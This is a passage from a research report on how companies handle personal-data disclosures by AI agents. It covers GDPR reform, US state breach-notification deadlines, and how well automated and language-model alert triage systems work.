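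The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It kept the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after the Parliament settles its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a website critical of many of the changes. The 72-hour rule was still in force in early December 2026.

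The Commission had also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which could have taken some disclosures by AI agents outside the GDPR. White & Case (2026), a law firm, expected the change to give some businesses stronger arguments that their data were not personal. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. The Council's position keeps the existing definition.

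Extending the deadline by 24 hours would help most over weekends. If the company counted as aware from the Friday alert, the deadline would move to Tuesday at 18:00, leaving 33 hours after the analyst opened the alert instead of nine. If the alert went unopened for three and a half days, only 12 hours would remain. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case, expects the extension to make "very little difference for most companies", because first reports will still have to be general, with details to follow.

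The higher threshold would save more work, mostly for lawyers. The example company's triage takes 272 hours a day, investigating the 90 real alerts takes another 112, and the 30 notices take 60. If only six of those 30 breaches were likely to result in a high risk, the notices would take 12 hours and the total would fall about 11%, from 444 hours to 396. Analysts would still have to read all 1,089 alerts, and someone would still have to assess the risk in each of the 90 real cases. The Council's June list of GDPR changes doesn't include any relief from the duty to record breaches.

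Breach notices might become quicker to write, since the Council wants a common template for them. But the Council rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU reporting portal. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each country would have its own entry point instead. A company without an EU establishment could still have to report the same breach in several countries.

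A higher threshold would also make mistakes in the risk assessment harder to catch. At present, a company that wrongly rates a serious breach as moderate must still report it to the regulator, which can order the company to tell the people affected. Under the proposal, the company would tell neither the regulator nor those people, and the only trace of the mistake might be an entry in its own records.

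## Meeting the deadlines of US state laws

The United States has no general federal breach notification law comparable to the GDPR. Every state has its own law, and the laws that apply depend mainly on where the affected people live. An analyst who finds that an agent sent a file to the wrong person therefore has to determine what kinds of data the file contained and which states the affected people live in.

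### Which disclosures count

The GDPR covers any personal data, but most state laws cover only listed types, usually when they appear with a person's name. New York's statute, *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers, biometric data, medical information, health insurance information and financial account details that would give access to the account. It also covers an email address or username together with its password. The Washington State Attorney General's Office has a longer list, which includes full dates of birth and passport numbers. A leaked spreadsheet of names and full birth dates can therefore be a breach for Washington residents but not for New York residents.

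Whether the law requires notification about the rota with forty employees' sick leave would also depend on the state. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a consumer group's survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, found that only 24 of the 51 laws explicitly cover medical information.

State laws also differ on what must happen to data for an incident to count as a breach. In New York, unauthorised access is enough, so a stranger who only looks at a page can cause a breach. California requires unauthorised acquisition, according to the law firm DWT's *California*. The difference matters for open links like those Muse created, because a visitor may read a page without saving it. It matters less for email, which leaves a copy in the recipient's mailbox.

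Many states also exempt encrypted data if the key is safe, but as under the GDPR, this will seldom help with an agent's mistake.

### Whether an AI agent is an "employee or agent"

New York's law exempts good-faith access by "an employee or agent of the business for the purposes of the business". California and Washington have similar clauses. A company might hope that "agent" also covers its AI agent.

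That reading is doubtful. The New York statute doesn't define "agent", but in law the word normally means a person or organisation with authority to act for someone else, such as a sales representative. Lawyers generally regard a computer program as a tool of whoever runs it.

Even if a court accepted the argument, it would rarely help, because the exception doesn't apply if the information is "subject to unauthorized disclosure". The exception could excuse an agent for reading a whole patient record when it needs only two laboratory results, but not for sending that record to the wrong client.

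The exception is more useful when the recipient is a colleague. Suppose an agent emails a payroll file to the wrong person in the finance department, who opens it to see what it is and then deletes it. She is an employee and acted in good faith, so the company has a reasonable case for not notifying anyone in New York, but it would have to show that she opened the file for business purposes. Under the GDPR, the company would still have to record the incident as a breach. The New York exception might also have covered engineers who came across user data while doing their work during Meta's March 2026 exposure, but not anyone who browsed it out of curiosity.

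### When harm is unlikely

New York has a second exception for an "inadvertent disclosure by persons authorized to access private information". It applies only if the business reasonably determines that the disclosure is unlikely to lead to misuse or financial harm. The business must keep a written record of that decision for five years and, if more than 500 New Yorkers are affected, send it to the attorney general within ten days.

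This fits a mistaken email well, but the word "persons" is again a problem. A company would probably have to argue that the employee who gave the agent its task made the disclosure. That reading is sensible because it would be odd to excuse a clerk's mistake but not the same mistake by the clerk's software. Still, a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on it for a file of Social Security numbers.

Florida, Colorado and Washington also waive notice to individuals when an investigation finds that harm or misuse is unlikely. California and Texas have no such test, so a company with customers in all five states may have to notify those in California and Texas about a disclosure it considers harmless.

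### Deadlines in seven states

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that, as of 1 January 2026, 20 of the 51 laws set fixed deadlines of between 30 and 60 days for notifying individuals. The true number is probably 21, because the survey leaves out Maine, which has a 30-day deadline according to the law firm Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements*. The other laws, including Illinois's, use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay".

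| State | Deadline for telling individuals | When the attorney general must be told | Event that starts the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30 days | More than 500 residents: within 15 days of telling them | Discovery, or notification by someone else |
| New York | 30 days | Any resident: no fixed number of days | Discovery |
| Texas | 60 days | At least 250 residents: 30 days | Determination that a breach occurred |
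| Florida | 30 days | At least 500 residents: 30 days | Determination, or reason to believe a breach occurred |
| Colorado | 30 days | At least 500 residents: 30 days | Determination that a breach occurred |
| Washington | 30 days | More than 500 residents: 30 days | Discovery |
| Illinois | No fixed number | More than 500 residents: no later than individuals | Discovery, or notification by someone else |

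California's *SB 446* introduced the 30-day and 15-day limits, which took effect in January 2026.

States that start the deadline when a company determines that a breach occurred give it time to investigate first. Florida gives less time, because its deadline can start once the company has reason to believe that a breach occurred, which may be well before it is sure. If reliable triage software labels an alert as a real disclosure, that label could arguably be reason enough.

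The 30-day limits also vary in strictness. California lets a company delay notice as long as necessary to determine the scope of the breach, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement* (2025). Washington does too, according to the law firm Constangy. New York removed this exception and now allows delay only for law enforcement, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *New York enacts immediate updates to breach notification law* (2025). A company that can't work out within 30 days whose data an agent disclosed will therefore find it harder to comply in New York than in California.

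When a vendor runs the agent and holds the data, people may wait longer to be notified of a breach. In New York, the vendor must immediately tell the company that owns the data, and must do so within 30 days at most. In California, the company's 30 days to notify people start when the vendor tells it about the breach.

Some sectors have stricter rules. Under the federal Regulation S-P, for example, investment firms must require their vendors to report incidents to them within 72 hours, according to BakerHostetler's *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026).

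### A spreadsheet sent to the wrong client

In a hypothetical case, a staffing company asks its agent to email a timesheet to a client. On Tuesday 1 December 2026, the agent instead sends a payroll spreadsheet to a different client. The spreadsheet holds the names and Social Security numbers of 1,400 of the company's temporary workers, who live in five states.

An analyst opens the alert on Friday 4 December and sees what happened, so that is the date of discovery. On Tuesday 8 December, an investigator confirms that the client received the file and that one of the client's employees opened it. The company could treat 8 December as the date of determination.

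| State | Workers | Letters due by | Attorney general |
|---|---:|---|---|
| California | 600 | 3 January | Yes, within 15 days of the letters |
| Texas | 300 | 6 February | Yes, by 7 January |
| Florida | 300 | 3 January | No |
| Washington | 150 | 3 January | No |
| New York | 50 | 3 January | Yes, no fixed date |

States differ in how many workers must be affected before the attorney general has to be notified. The mistake affects as many workers in Florida as in Texas, but Texas requires this notice and Florida doesn't. New York requires it even though only 50 workers there are affected, and also requires notice to the department of state and the state police. In Texas, the notice to the attorney general is due a month before the letters to workers.

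The company asks the client to delete the file, and the client confirms in writing that it has. The company might then be able to skip the letters to the 500 workers in Florida, Washington and New York. But it would still have to write to the 900 in California and Texas, and the other 500 would probably hear about the incident from their colleagues, so writing to everyone is simpler than justifying the difference.

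The company posts all 1,400 letters on Friday 18 December, which gives it until 2 January to send a sample to California's attorney general. It also has to pay for identity-theft protection for the Californians, since Privacy Rights Clearinghouse lists California among six jurisdictions that require this. Under the GDPR, a first notice to the regulator would have been due on 7 December.

The hours below are assumptions, and a company with letter templates would need fewer.

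| Task | Hours |
|---|---:|
| Match each worker to a state | 4 |
| Contact the client and get written confirmation of deletion | 3 |
| Decide whether unlikely harm excuses any of the letters | 4 |
| Write letters with the contents each state requires | 6 |
| Notify the authorities in California, Texas and New York | 4 |
| Arrange postage and identity-theft protection | 4 |
| Record the decisions | 1 |
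| **Total** | **26** |

One person with six productive hours a day could do this in under five working days, well within the 30-day limit. But if five of the example company's 90 real alerts a day were like this one, they would take 130 hours of work daily, almost half the time needed to triage all 1,089 alerts.

The penalties for missing a deadline are much smaller than under the GDPR. In New York, a court can fine a business that knowingly or recklessly breaks the law $5,000 or up to $20 for each person it failed to notify, whichever is more, with the per-person total capped at $250,000. For the 50 New Yorkers here, the fine would be $5,000. The court can also award them their actual losses. The people affected could also sue, but BakerHostetler found that only 4% of its cases with fewer than 1,000 notified people led to a lawsuit.

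### The same mistake with private messages

Suppose the agent had instead sent the client an export of the workers' private messages. Messages aren't on the lists, so unless they contain listed information, the company has no duty under these five breach laws to notify the workers or an attorney general or to pay for identity-theft protection, and no deadline applies. Only four of the 26 hours remain, for contacting the client and recording the decision.

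But somebody has to check what the messages contain. One worker may have mentioned a diagnosis, another may have sent a colleague a password, and a full date of birth would count in Washington. If the export holds 10,000 messages, reading them at 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours, more than twice as long as the whole spreadsheet case.

Software can find Social Security numbers quickly because they follow a pattern. Simple detectors, like the early stages of Ogundoyin and Ikram's tool, would often miss a message like "back from chemo on Thursday" because it has no fixed format.

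The messages could also do more damage than the spreadsheet. A worker can freeze her credit file after her Social Security number leaks, but she can't undo a client's discovery that she is looking for another job or having an affair. Under the GDPR, the messages would be personal data and the company would have to assess that risk. The company could decide that the messages contained no data listed in the five state breach laws and tell nobody, though its contracts or other privacy laws might still require it to act.

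### How long notice takes in practice

State attorneys general publish many of the breach reports they receive, but few of the published figures separate the time taken to discover a breach from the time taken to give notice.

Washington State has published the average "life cycle" of a breach, which is the time from its start until the organisation has discovered it and restored its systems. The average rose from 139 days in 2018 to 277 in 2019, largely because organisations took longer to discover breaches, according to the excerpt in *Washington State Attorney General's Office 2019 Data Breach Report* (Dissent, 2020). The life cycle doesn't include the time until people receive their notification letters. The *2024 Data Breach Report* (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2024) counts 279 breaches but gives no figures on delay.

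The state's individual records do show when an organisation became aware of a breach and when it reported it. According to a commercial copy of these records, described by Yang in *WA Data Breach Notifications*, Quatrro Business Support Services became aware of a ransomware attack on 7 December 2025 and reported it about nine months later, on 9 September 2026. But the record lists the time to contain the attack as zero days. A single record can't show how common such delays are, and Washington's allowance for determining the scope of a breach may explain this one.

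*On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) analysed public records from eight states, including Maine, and found that the delay between a breach and its notification was getting longer. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse looked at California notices from 2020 to 2025 that gave both the date of the breach and the date of notice, and found that only about 10% would have met a 30-day deadline. Measuring from the date of the breach probably makes companies look slower than they were, because the legal deadline runs from discovery and a breach may go undiscovered for months.

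BakerHostetler, a law firm that handled more than 1,250 incidents in 2025, gives the clearest breakdown of response times. Breaches took a median of 3 days to discover, and most organisations contained them the same day. Forensic investigations took a median of 23 days. Organisations sent notice a median of 59 days after discovery, almost twice the 30 days that California, New York and Florida now allow.

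*How to accelerate breach notification timeframes*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the firm's 2019 report, in which organisations took an average of 66 days to discover a breach and another 56 to notify people. By 2025, the firm's average for discovery had fallen to 29 days, but its average for notification had risen to 62.

For these incidents, the slow steps came after detection. The investigation took 31 days on average, about half of the 62 days. The rest presumably went to working out whose data was involved, finding addresses and preparing letters. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, describes a waste company that investigated a 2022 ransomware attack for two years and reported the breach two months after the investigation ended.

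Fixed deadlines seem to have made little difference to how quickly breaches are reported. Government Technology reports that in Comparitech's study of ransomware breaches from 2018 to 2023, reporting took an average of 3.9 months in states with a fixed time limit and 4.2 months in the others. Even with a legal deadline, a company can't write to the people affected until it knows whose data was stolen.

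An agent's mistaken email should be quicker to investigate than most of these incidents. Nearly half of BakerHostetler's cases were network intrusions, in which investigators have to reconstruct what an intruder took, and only 8% were inadvertent disclosures. When an agent emails a spreadsheet, the agent's logs should record which file it sent and to whom. Letters could go out within two weeks, as they do in the example.

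Detection, however, may well be slower. Ransomware attackers announce themselves because they want to be paid, but a client who receives the wrong spreadsheet may delete it without telling anyone. The firm's figures also exclude undiscovered breaches.

None of these sources reports triage time separately. The time to discovery includes the time an alert waits for an analyst, so a median of three days means that any such wait was at most three days in at least half of the incidents. With ten analysts, the example company would have a 35-day queue, which is longer than BakerHostetler's median investigation. Triage would then be the slowest step, but most state deadlines would not have started because nobody would have discovered the breach yet.

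Washington's attorney general proposed in 2024 to cut the state's deadline from 30 days to three, citing the GDPR's 72 hours as a precedent. But that deadline applies to a first notice to the regulator, which can be incomplete, while the Washington proposal also covers letters to individuals. Under the proposal, the staffing company would have had to mail its 150 Washington letters by Monday 7 December, the day before its investigator confirmed who had opened the file.

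## What automated triage does and how well it works

Most alerts in the example company's 35-day queue are false. Software that could close them without also closing real ones would shorten the queue more than a few extra analysts could. Automated triage attempts this in several steps, each of which still requires a human decision.

### From alert to decision

Suppose an agent sends the rota with the sick-leave tab to three cleaning contractors. One scanner flags each email and a second flags each attachment, producing six alerts.

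The software first removes duplicates by merging the two alerts about each email. Someone has to define in advance what counts as a duplicate. If the definition is "same file, same day", the software will merge all six alerts into one, and the reviewer may ask only one contractor to delete the file.

Next, the software groups the three remaining alerts into one case, because the same agent sent the same file during the same task. The reviewer reads the file once instead of three times, but still has to check that the alerts belong together. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver and Batta, 2024) describes a system at the software company Broadcom that groups similar alerts and can in theory handle 20 million an hour. On customers' data, it improved the ratio of real to false alerts about sixfold. The same improvement at the example company would leave about 167 false alerts a day instead of 999, if the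 system kept all the real ones.

The software then ranks the cases, and a person decides what makes a case urgent, such as the number of people affected or the type of data. A trained model can rank cases worse than a simple count does. *CT0* (2026) reports a test in which 1.59 million alerts formed about 47,000 groups, and people could review a quarter of the groups. Ranking by the number of alerts alone put 42.4% of the attack-related groups in that quarter. The model put only 6.0% there, far fewer than a random choice would have. The model had little information to use, only the type of alert and a rough count. But ranking by count would probably put a disclosure such as a single wrong attachment near the bottom.

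To gather evidence, the software might open the rota, find the second tab, read the agent's instructions and look up what each contractor is supposed to receive. A person decides which systems the software may search, which matters because it will itself read sick-leave records. A person also makes the enquiries that software can't, such as phoning a contractor.

Finally, the software closes the case or escalates it. A person sets the threshold for closing and investigates whatever the software escalates.

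### Models trained on analysts' decisions

The best evidence from live use comes from AACT, a system at the security company Sophos, whose analysts monitor many customers' networks. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) trained it to predict whether an analyst would investigate an alert. For each new alert, AACT looks up how often analysts investigated alerts of the same type over the past day, week and month, both at that customer and across all customers. It also looks up these rates for the accounts and machines involved, and checks how long ago that type of alert last appeared. AACT closes the alert if the predicted chance of an investigation is below a threshold.

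Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. It missed an estimated 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation, based on a sample of alerts that it would have closed but sent to people instead.

A company would find it harder to match that miss rate for agent disclosures. Nearly every attack behind AACT's missed alerts also set off other alerts, which AACT passed on, so only two security events escaped completely. But an agent that sends the wrong attachment may set off only one alert. The 1.36% also depends on the analysts' judgement, because a threat they would also have overlooked counts as a miss only if somebody later corrected the label. Both events escaped because analysts had mislabelled alerts and AACT had learned from the wrong labels.

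AACT's results depend heavily on its threshold. Turcotte and colleagues also tested it on 474,034 alerts that the live system had left for people. With a cautious threshold, it could close 34% of them while missing 1.5% of the ones analysts had investigated. With the standard threshold of 0.5, it missed about 22% of the investigated alerts and, judging from its other scores, closed about two-thirds of the total.

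On a public dataset of simulated attacks, AACT missed 9.0% of the malicious alerts. A far simpler method, based only on how often analysts had found that type of alert malicious, missed 12.4% while closing the same share of alerts. Most of the benefit therefore came from a single statistic that any SOC could calculate.

DeepCASE, an older system, missed 6.8% in the same comparison, excluding alerts it did not classify. Including those alerts raises the figure to 33.0%, which overstates its misses because unclassified alerts would normally go to a person.

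DeepCASE compares each alert with earlier alerts on the same machine and groups similar sequences. An analyst labels a sample from each group, and later alerts get the label of the group they resemble. In the original 2022 test, it cut analysts' workload by 90.5% and almost never underestimated a risk, according to figures in a survey by Ndichu and colleagues.

In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) re-tested DeepCASE on 24.5 million alerts from an educational institution. The five weeks of data contained no real incidents, so they used ten replayed attacks. The table covers the test portion of the data, which includes 615 attack alerts.

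| Method | Alerts left for people | Attack alerts recognised | Attack alerts wrongly closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.4 million | – | – |
| DeepCASE alone | 104,900 | 2 | 3 |
| Disabling noisy rules alone | 78,700 | – | 0 |
| Disabling noisy rules, then DeepCASE | 12,300 | 441 | 0 |

DeepCASE alone closed 99.5% of the alerts but hardly any of the attack alerts. However, it recognised only two of the attack alerts and left the other 610 for people to find among more than 104,000 harmless ones. Disabling noisy rules, which needs no machine learning, removed more alerts than DeepCASE did, and DeepCASE worked much better on the alerts that remained.

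Both methods probably look better here than they would in practice. Teuwen and colleagues copied some attack alerts from the test data into the training data because DeepCASE would otherwise have had none to learn from. Disabling rules missed no attacks, partly because the data held only ten. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that triage deals with one alert at a time, whereas narrowing a rule is permanent. A narrowed rule may therefore lose the SOC an alert that would have revealed another attack.

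### Language models that read one alert

A system that learns from past decisions has few relevant examples when a new type of alert appears. A language model can read an unfamiliar alert and give reasons for its verdict. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several models, each trained for one kind of threat. A model in the cloud chooses which of them should handle an alert. The chosen model runs on the company's own computers, where it grades the alert's risk and gives three to five short reasons. Keeping the detailed analysis in-house would be useful when data has leaked, because the alert may contain that data.

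The system graded 94.2% of alerts correctly. That figure doesn't show how many serious alerts it graded too low.

Some tests are too small to be informative. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a language model scored perfectly on six synthetic alerts, four of which apparently represented real incidents. A model that misses a third of real incidents would still catch all four about one time in five.

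A model that reads only the alert also lacks any information that isn't in it. For example, the alert about the rota may include the contractor's address and the file name, but it won't include the contract.

### Language-model agents that search for evidence

A language model with search tools could look up the contract. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) developed CORTEX, which divides this work among several agents. One decides which checks an alert needs, others search logs and user records, and another combines the findings into a report. If any check gives grounds for escalation, CORTEX escalates the alert.

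Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with single models, using a collection of several thousand investigations from real SOCs.

| Measure | One model, alert only | One model with search tools | CORTEX |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False-positive rate | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| F1 score for real alerts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Tool calls per alert | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Tokens (word fragments) per alert | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |
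| Median time per alert | 28 seconds | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |

If the false-positive rate has its usual meaning, CORTEX would escalate about 142 of the example company's 999 false alerts a day, and the single model with search tools would escalate about 249. Compared with the single model, CORTEX would save reviewers 27 hours a day. It would need about 46 hours of computing time a day, which two copies running in parallel could provide.

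The main results don't include a miss rate. The F1 score combines the share of real alerts that a system catches with the share of its escalations that are right, with a maximum of 1. A system that scores 0.78 could miss anywhere from none to 36% of the real alerts. The false-positive rate is also hard to interpret, because Wei and colleagues describe it as based on alerts that the system called non-actionable, and wrongly calling an alert non-actionable would normally count as a miss. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a vendor.

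Search tools alone don't make triage reliable. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) compared five common approaches with their own design. Each common approach missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts, while their design missed 3.1%.

### Evidence from real security operations centres

Few systems have a track record in live use like AACT's. Of the 87 core studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey, only nine had evidence from real SOC data or live operation. Another 65 relied on public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and 13 on weaker evidence. Six of the nine were peer-reviewed tests of a system with analysts involved. Four of those six share authors with the survey, and one of the other two is the original DeepCASE study.

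Only one core study tested its system in more than one environment. The survey also includes very few negative results, which Ndichu and colleagues treat as a sign of publication bias. A company should therefore expect its own results to be worse than the published ones until it has measured them.

### Microsoft's triage agent for data-loss alerts

The product most similar to a triage tool for AI agents' disclosures is an agent in Purview, Microsoft's data-security software. It handles alerts about data leaving an organisation and about risky behaviour by insiders. According to Microsoft's launch announcement, the agent examines the content and possible intent behind each alert, labels it "Needs attention" or "Less urgent", and gives its reasons. An administrator chooses which policies it covers and can correct it in ordinary language, for example by explaining that an action is routine for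 a certain group. The agent adapts within a few hours. At the example company, an administrator could tell it that sending payslips to the payroll firm is routine.

In a demonstration video, Microsoft shows the agent narrowing a queue of 200 alerts to 40 that need attention. One alert concerns an engineer who is about to leave the company, has copied design files to removable media, and has given a private Gmail account access to a shared site. The site contains nothing that would normally trigger a data-protection policy. The analyst can open the files before confirming whether the agent's findings are right.

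Neither the announcement nor the video gives an error rate, so a customer can't tell from them how many of the other 160 alerts were real. The triage agent may also be less useful for mistakes by AI agents, because an AI agent that attaches the wrong file usually has no underlying intention to detect, unlike the engineer, whose actions over several days suggested one.

### Analysts with AI help

Software can also help analysts without making decisions for them. In 2023, Microsoft tested its Security Copilot, an assistant based on GPT-4, with 149 novice analysts. According to Ndichu and colleagues' summary, those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the result. Experienced analysts might gain less, though newer models might help more.

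If the example company's analysts worked about 26% faster, the company would still need roughly 35 of them to read every alert. Helping analysts with each alert saves much less labour than removing most of the alerts.

In another study that Ndichu and colleagues summarise, 45 analysts in one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven per analyst a month. The most common use was to understand, analyse or write commands (31%), followed by writing and editing text (22%). The analysts mostly used it to make sense of what they saw and seldom asked it to make important decisions. The study didn't measure whether their investigations improved.

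Ndichu and colleagues propose that researchers count the time analysts spend checking the AI's work and switching between tools. An assistant that saves four minutes of reading but adds five minutes of checking makes the analyst slower.

### The example company with automated triage

Suppose the example company installs software that passes on 95% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. Analysts then receive 85.5 real alerts and 99.9 false ones a day, or about 185 in total instead of 1,089. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes about 46 hours, so the company needs eight analysts instead of 46. The software wrongly closes 4.5 real alerts a day, in addition to the 10 disclosures that the monitor never flags.

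The company can change this balance by moving the closing threshold. The pass rates below are assumptions.

| Threshold | Real alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Alerts for people | Analysts | Real alerts closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No automated triage | 100% | 100% | 1,089 | 46 | 0 |
| Cautious | 99% | 30% | 389 | 17 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 95% | 10% | 185 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Aggressive | 85% | 3% | 106 | 5 | 13.5 |

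The cautious row is close to what AACT achieved. If the live alerts had the same mix as the Sophos dataset, AACT passed on nearly 99% of the real alerts and about 30% of the false ones. Matching the middle row would require a better system or easier alerts.

Moving from the aggressive threshold to the middle one takes three more analysts and keeps nine disclosures a day from being wrongly closed, or three per analyst. Moving from the middle threshold to the cautious one takes nine more analysts and prevents another 3.6 wrongful closures a day. Removing automated triage entirely would take another 29 analysts and prevent the last 0.9 a day. The company could probably prevent more harm by spending that money on improving the monitor, which misses 10 disclosures a day.

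Eight analysts can review 192 alerts a day, so 185 a day would take up about 97% of their capacity and leave time for only about seven more. Waits rise steeply at that level. If a faulty rule produced 500 identical false alerts, the software would probably treat them all alike. If it passed them all to the analysts, eight analysts would need about 76 days to clear them alongside their usual alerts, and ten analysts would need about nine days.

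Fifteen minutes per alert may be more than the company needs. At Sophos, 95% of triage times were about 16 minutes or less, so the average was probably well below 15. But the alerts that remain after automated triage may be harder than average, because the software has already closed the easy ones.

Analysts will also overlook some of the real alerts that reach them. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this effect. When the simulated analysts had time to review every alert instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks detected also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts recognised only 90% of the attacks they saw.

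If the example company's analysts miss 20% of real alerts, they will find 72 disclosures a day by reading everything and 68 after automated triage. But about 46% of the alerts they read after triage are real, compared with 8.3% before. Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment suggests that people miss a smaller share of real cases when those cases are more common. If this effect brought the analysts' miss rate below 16%, they would find more disclosures with triage than without it.

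The choice is easier for a company with only ten analysts. Without automated triage, they would see about 20 to 60 real alerts a day, depending on the order in which they read the alerts. After triage at the middle threshold, they can read all 185 alerts and see 85 or 86 real ones.

### Ranking or closing

A company can let the software close alerts or only rank them. Ranking keeps every alert in the queue, but if eight analysts read the top 192 alerts each day, almost 900 stay unread, and most of those will never reach the top. In practice, the software has closed them, but nobody has recorded a decision to do so or set a limit on how many may be real incidents.

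Ranking works well when people can read nearly every alert, because a poor ranking then only delays the review of some real alerts. The average company in Microsoft's 2024 survey could read nearly all of its alerts with one more analyst.

On a busy day, analysts who use ranking read the same number of alerts as usual, so more real ones may stay unread. If the software uses a fixed closing threshold instead, it passes on more alerts and the backlog grows, but managers can at least see that the team needs help.

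If a company does let the software close alerts, it should record the reason for each closure and name a person responsible for the threshold. It also needs to review a sample of the closed alerts, because otherwise it can't know whether it is missing 4.5 disclosures a day or 40.

The company could use different methods for different alerts. It could begin with ranking alone and record which alerts the software would have closed, while analysts still review alerts from the whole list. It could then let the software close types of alert where it rarely makes mistakes and a mistake would do little harm, such as internal meeting notes sent to the wrong team. For health data, it could have a person review every alert unless the recipient is on a short approved list, such as the occupational health service. An analyst would then see the alert about the rota whatever score the software gave it.

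## How automated triage fails

At its middle threshold, the example company assumed that its software wrongly closes 5% of real alerts. The five common language-model approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested wrongly closed between 40% and 70%. At 40%, the example company would miss 36 disclosures a day instead of 4.5. The researchers recorded every search the software made, so they could also look for the causes of these errors.

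### Five methods and 1,247 alerts

The ALERT-BENCH benchmark replays four days of recorded network activity that includes an attack on a web server. The software receives one alert at a time, with no other evidence, and has to decide what to look up in the logs before it closes or escalates the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. The five methods tested all used the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools.

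| Method | Procedure | Attack alerts missed | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 40% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 | 51% |
| ReAct | Searches step by step, using each result to choose the next search | 116 | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 54% |
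| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 158 | 70% |

The simplest method did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more attack alerts.

Automated triage failed partly because the software treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five methods, the software closed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole test, so an alert closed this way was about as likely to be an attack as any other alert in the test.

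A search may find nothing only because the software looked for the wrong thing. For example, it might search the rota for "medical" and "diagnosis", find neither because the second tab is headed "Absences", and close the alert.

Self-review also made decisions less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions when it reviewed its own work, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. In 74 of the 95 cases, it had found no new records and was only reinterpreting the ones it had. Most of its changes turned closures into escalations, which raised its false escalations from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and introduced 132, mostly the more dangerous kind, in which an alert about a real attack is closed. It caught 121 attack alerts before the review and only 67 afterwards.

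The third cause was that the software needed no stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. ReAct made an average of 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one, and three of the other methods showed the same pattern. Closing an alert should require stronger evidence because missed incidents, unlike mistaken escalations, usually go unnoticed.

### How AIDA works

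Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA, a four-part system, to deal with these three causes. One of their examples is an alert about seven logins to an employee's mail account in three minutes.

The first component, the Strategist, is a language model that decides what to look up. It passes each request to the Executor, ordinary software that runs the search and writes the result in a shared ledger. The ledger distinguishes searches that found nothing from searches that failed to run. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to propose a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it. Here it proposed escalation because the logins seemed too close together for a person.

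A second language model, the Adversary, then challenges the proposal. It receives the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake. In this case it produced two objections: there had been no failed logins, and a mail program reconnecting would look the same.

A third language model, the Judge, decides whether to escalate or close the alert. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of an attack. To close an alert, it needs positive evidence of an innocent explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. If something important is missing, it can start another round of searches, up to three rounds in all. It correctly closed the login alert.

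AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five methods, but only about 12 of its roughly 230 escalations were false. It made twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, which would come to about $120 a day at the example company.

Most of that improvement may have come from the Strategist. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50, as many as the complete system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The Adversary and the Judge mainly removed false escalations. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, all of them to escalate harmless alerts. The Strategist is instructed to treat a missed attack as far worse than a needless escalation, and not to treat finding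 nothing as evidence of innocence. A company could add similar instructions to its own triage software in an afternoon, though Tsegai and colleagues didn't test their effect separately.

### Why AIDA's result may not carry over

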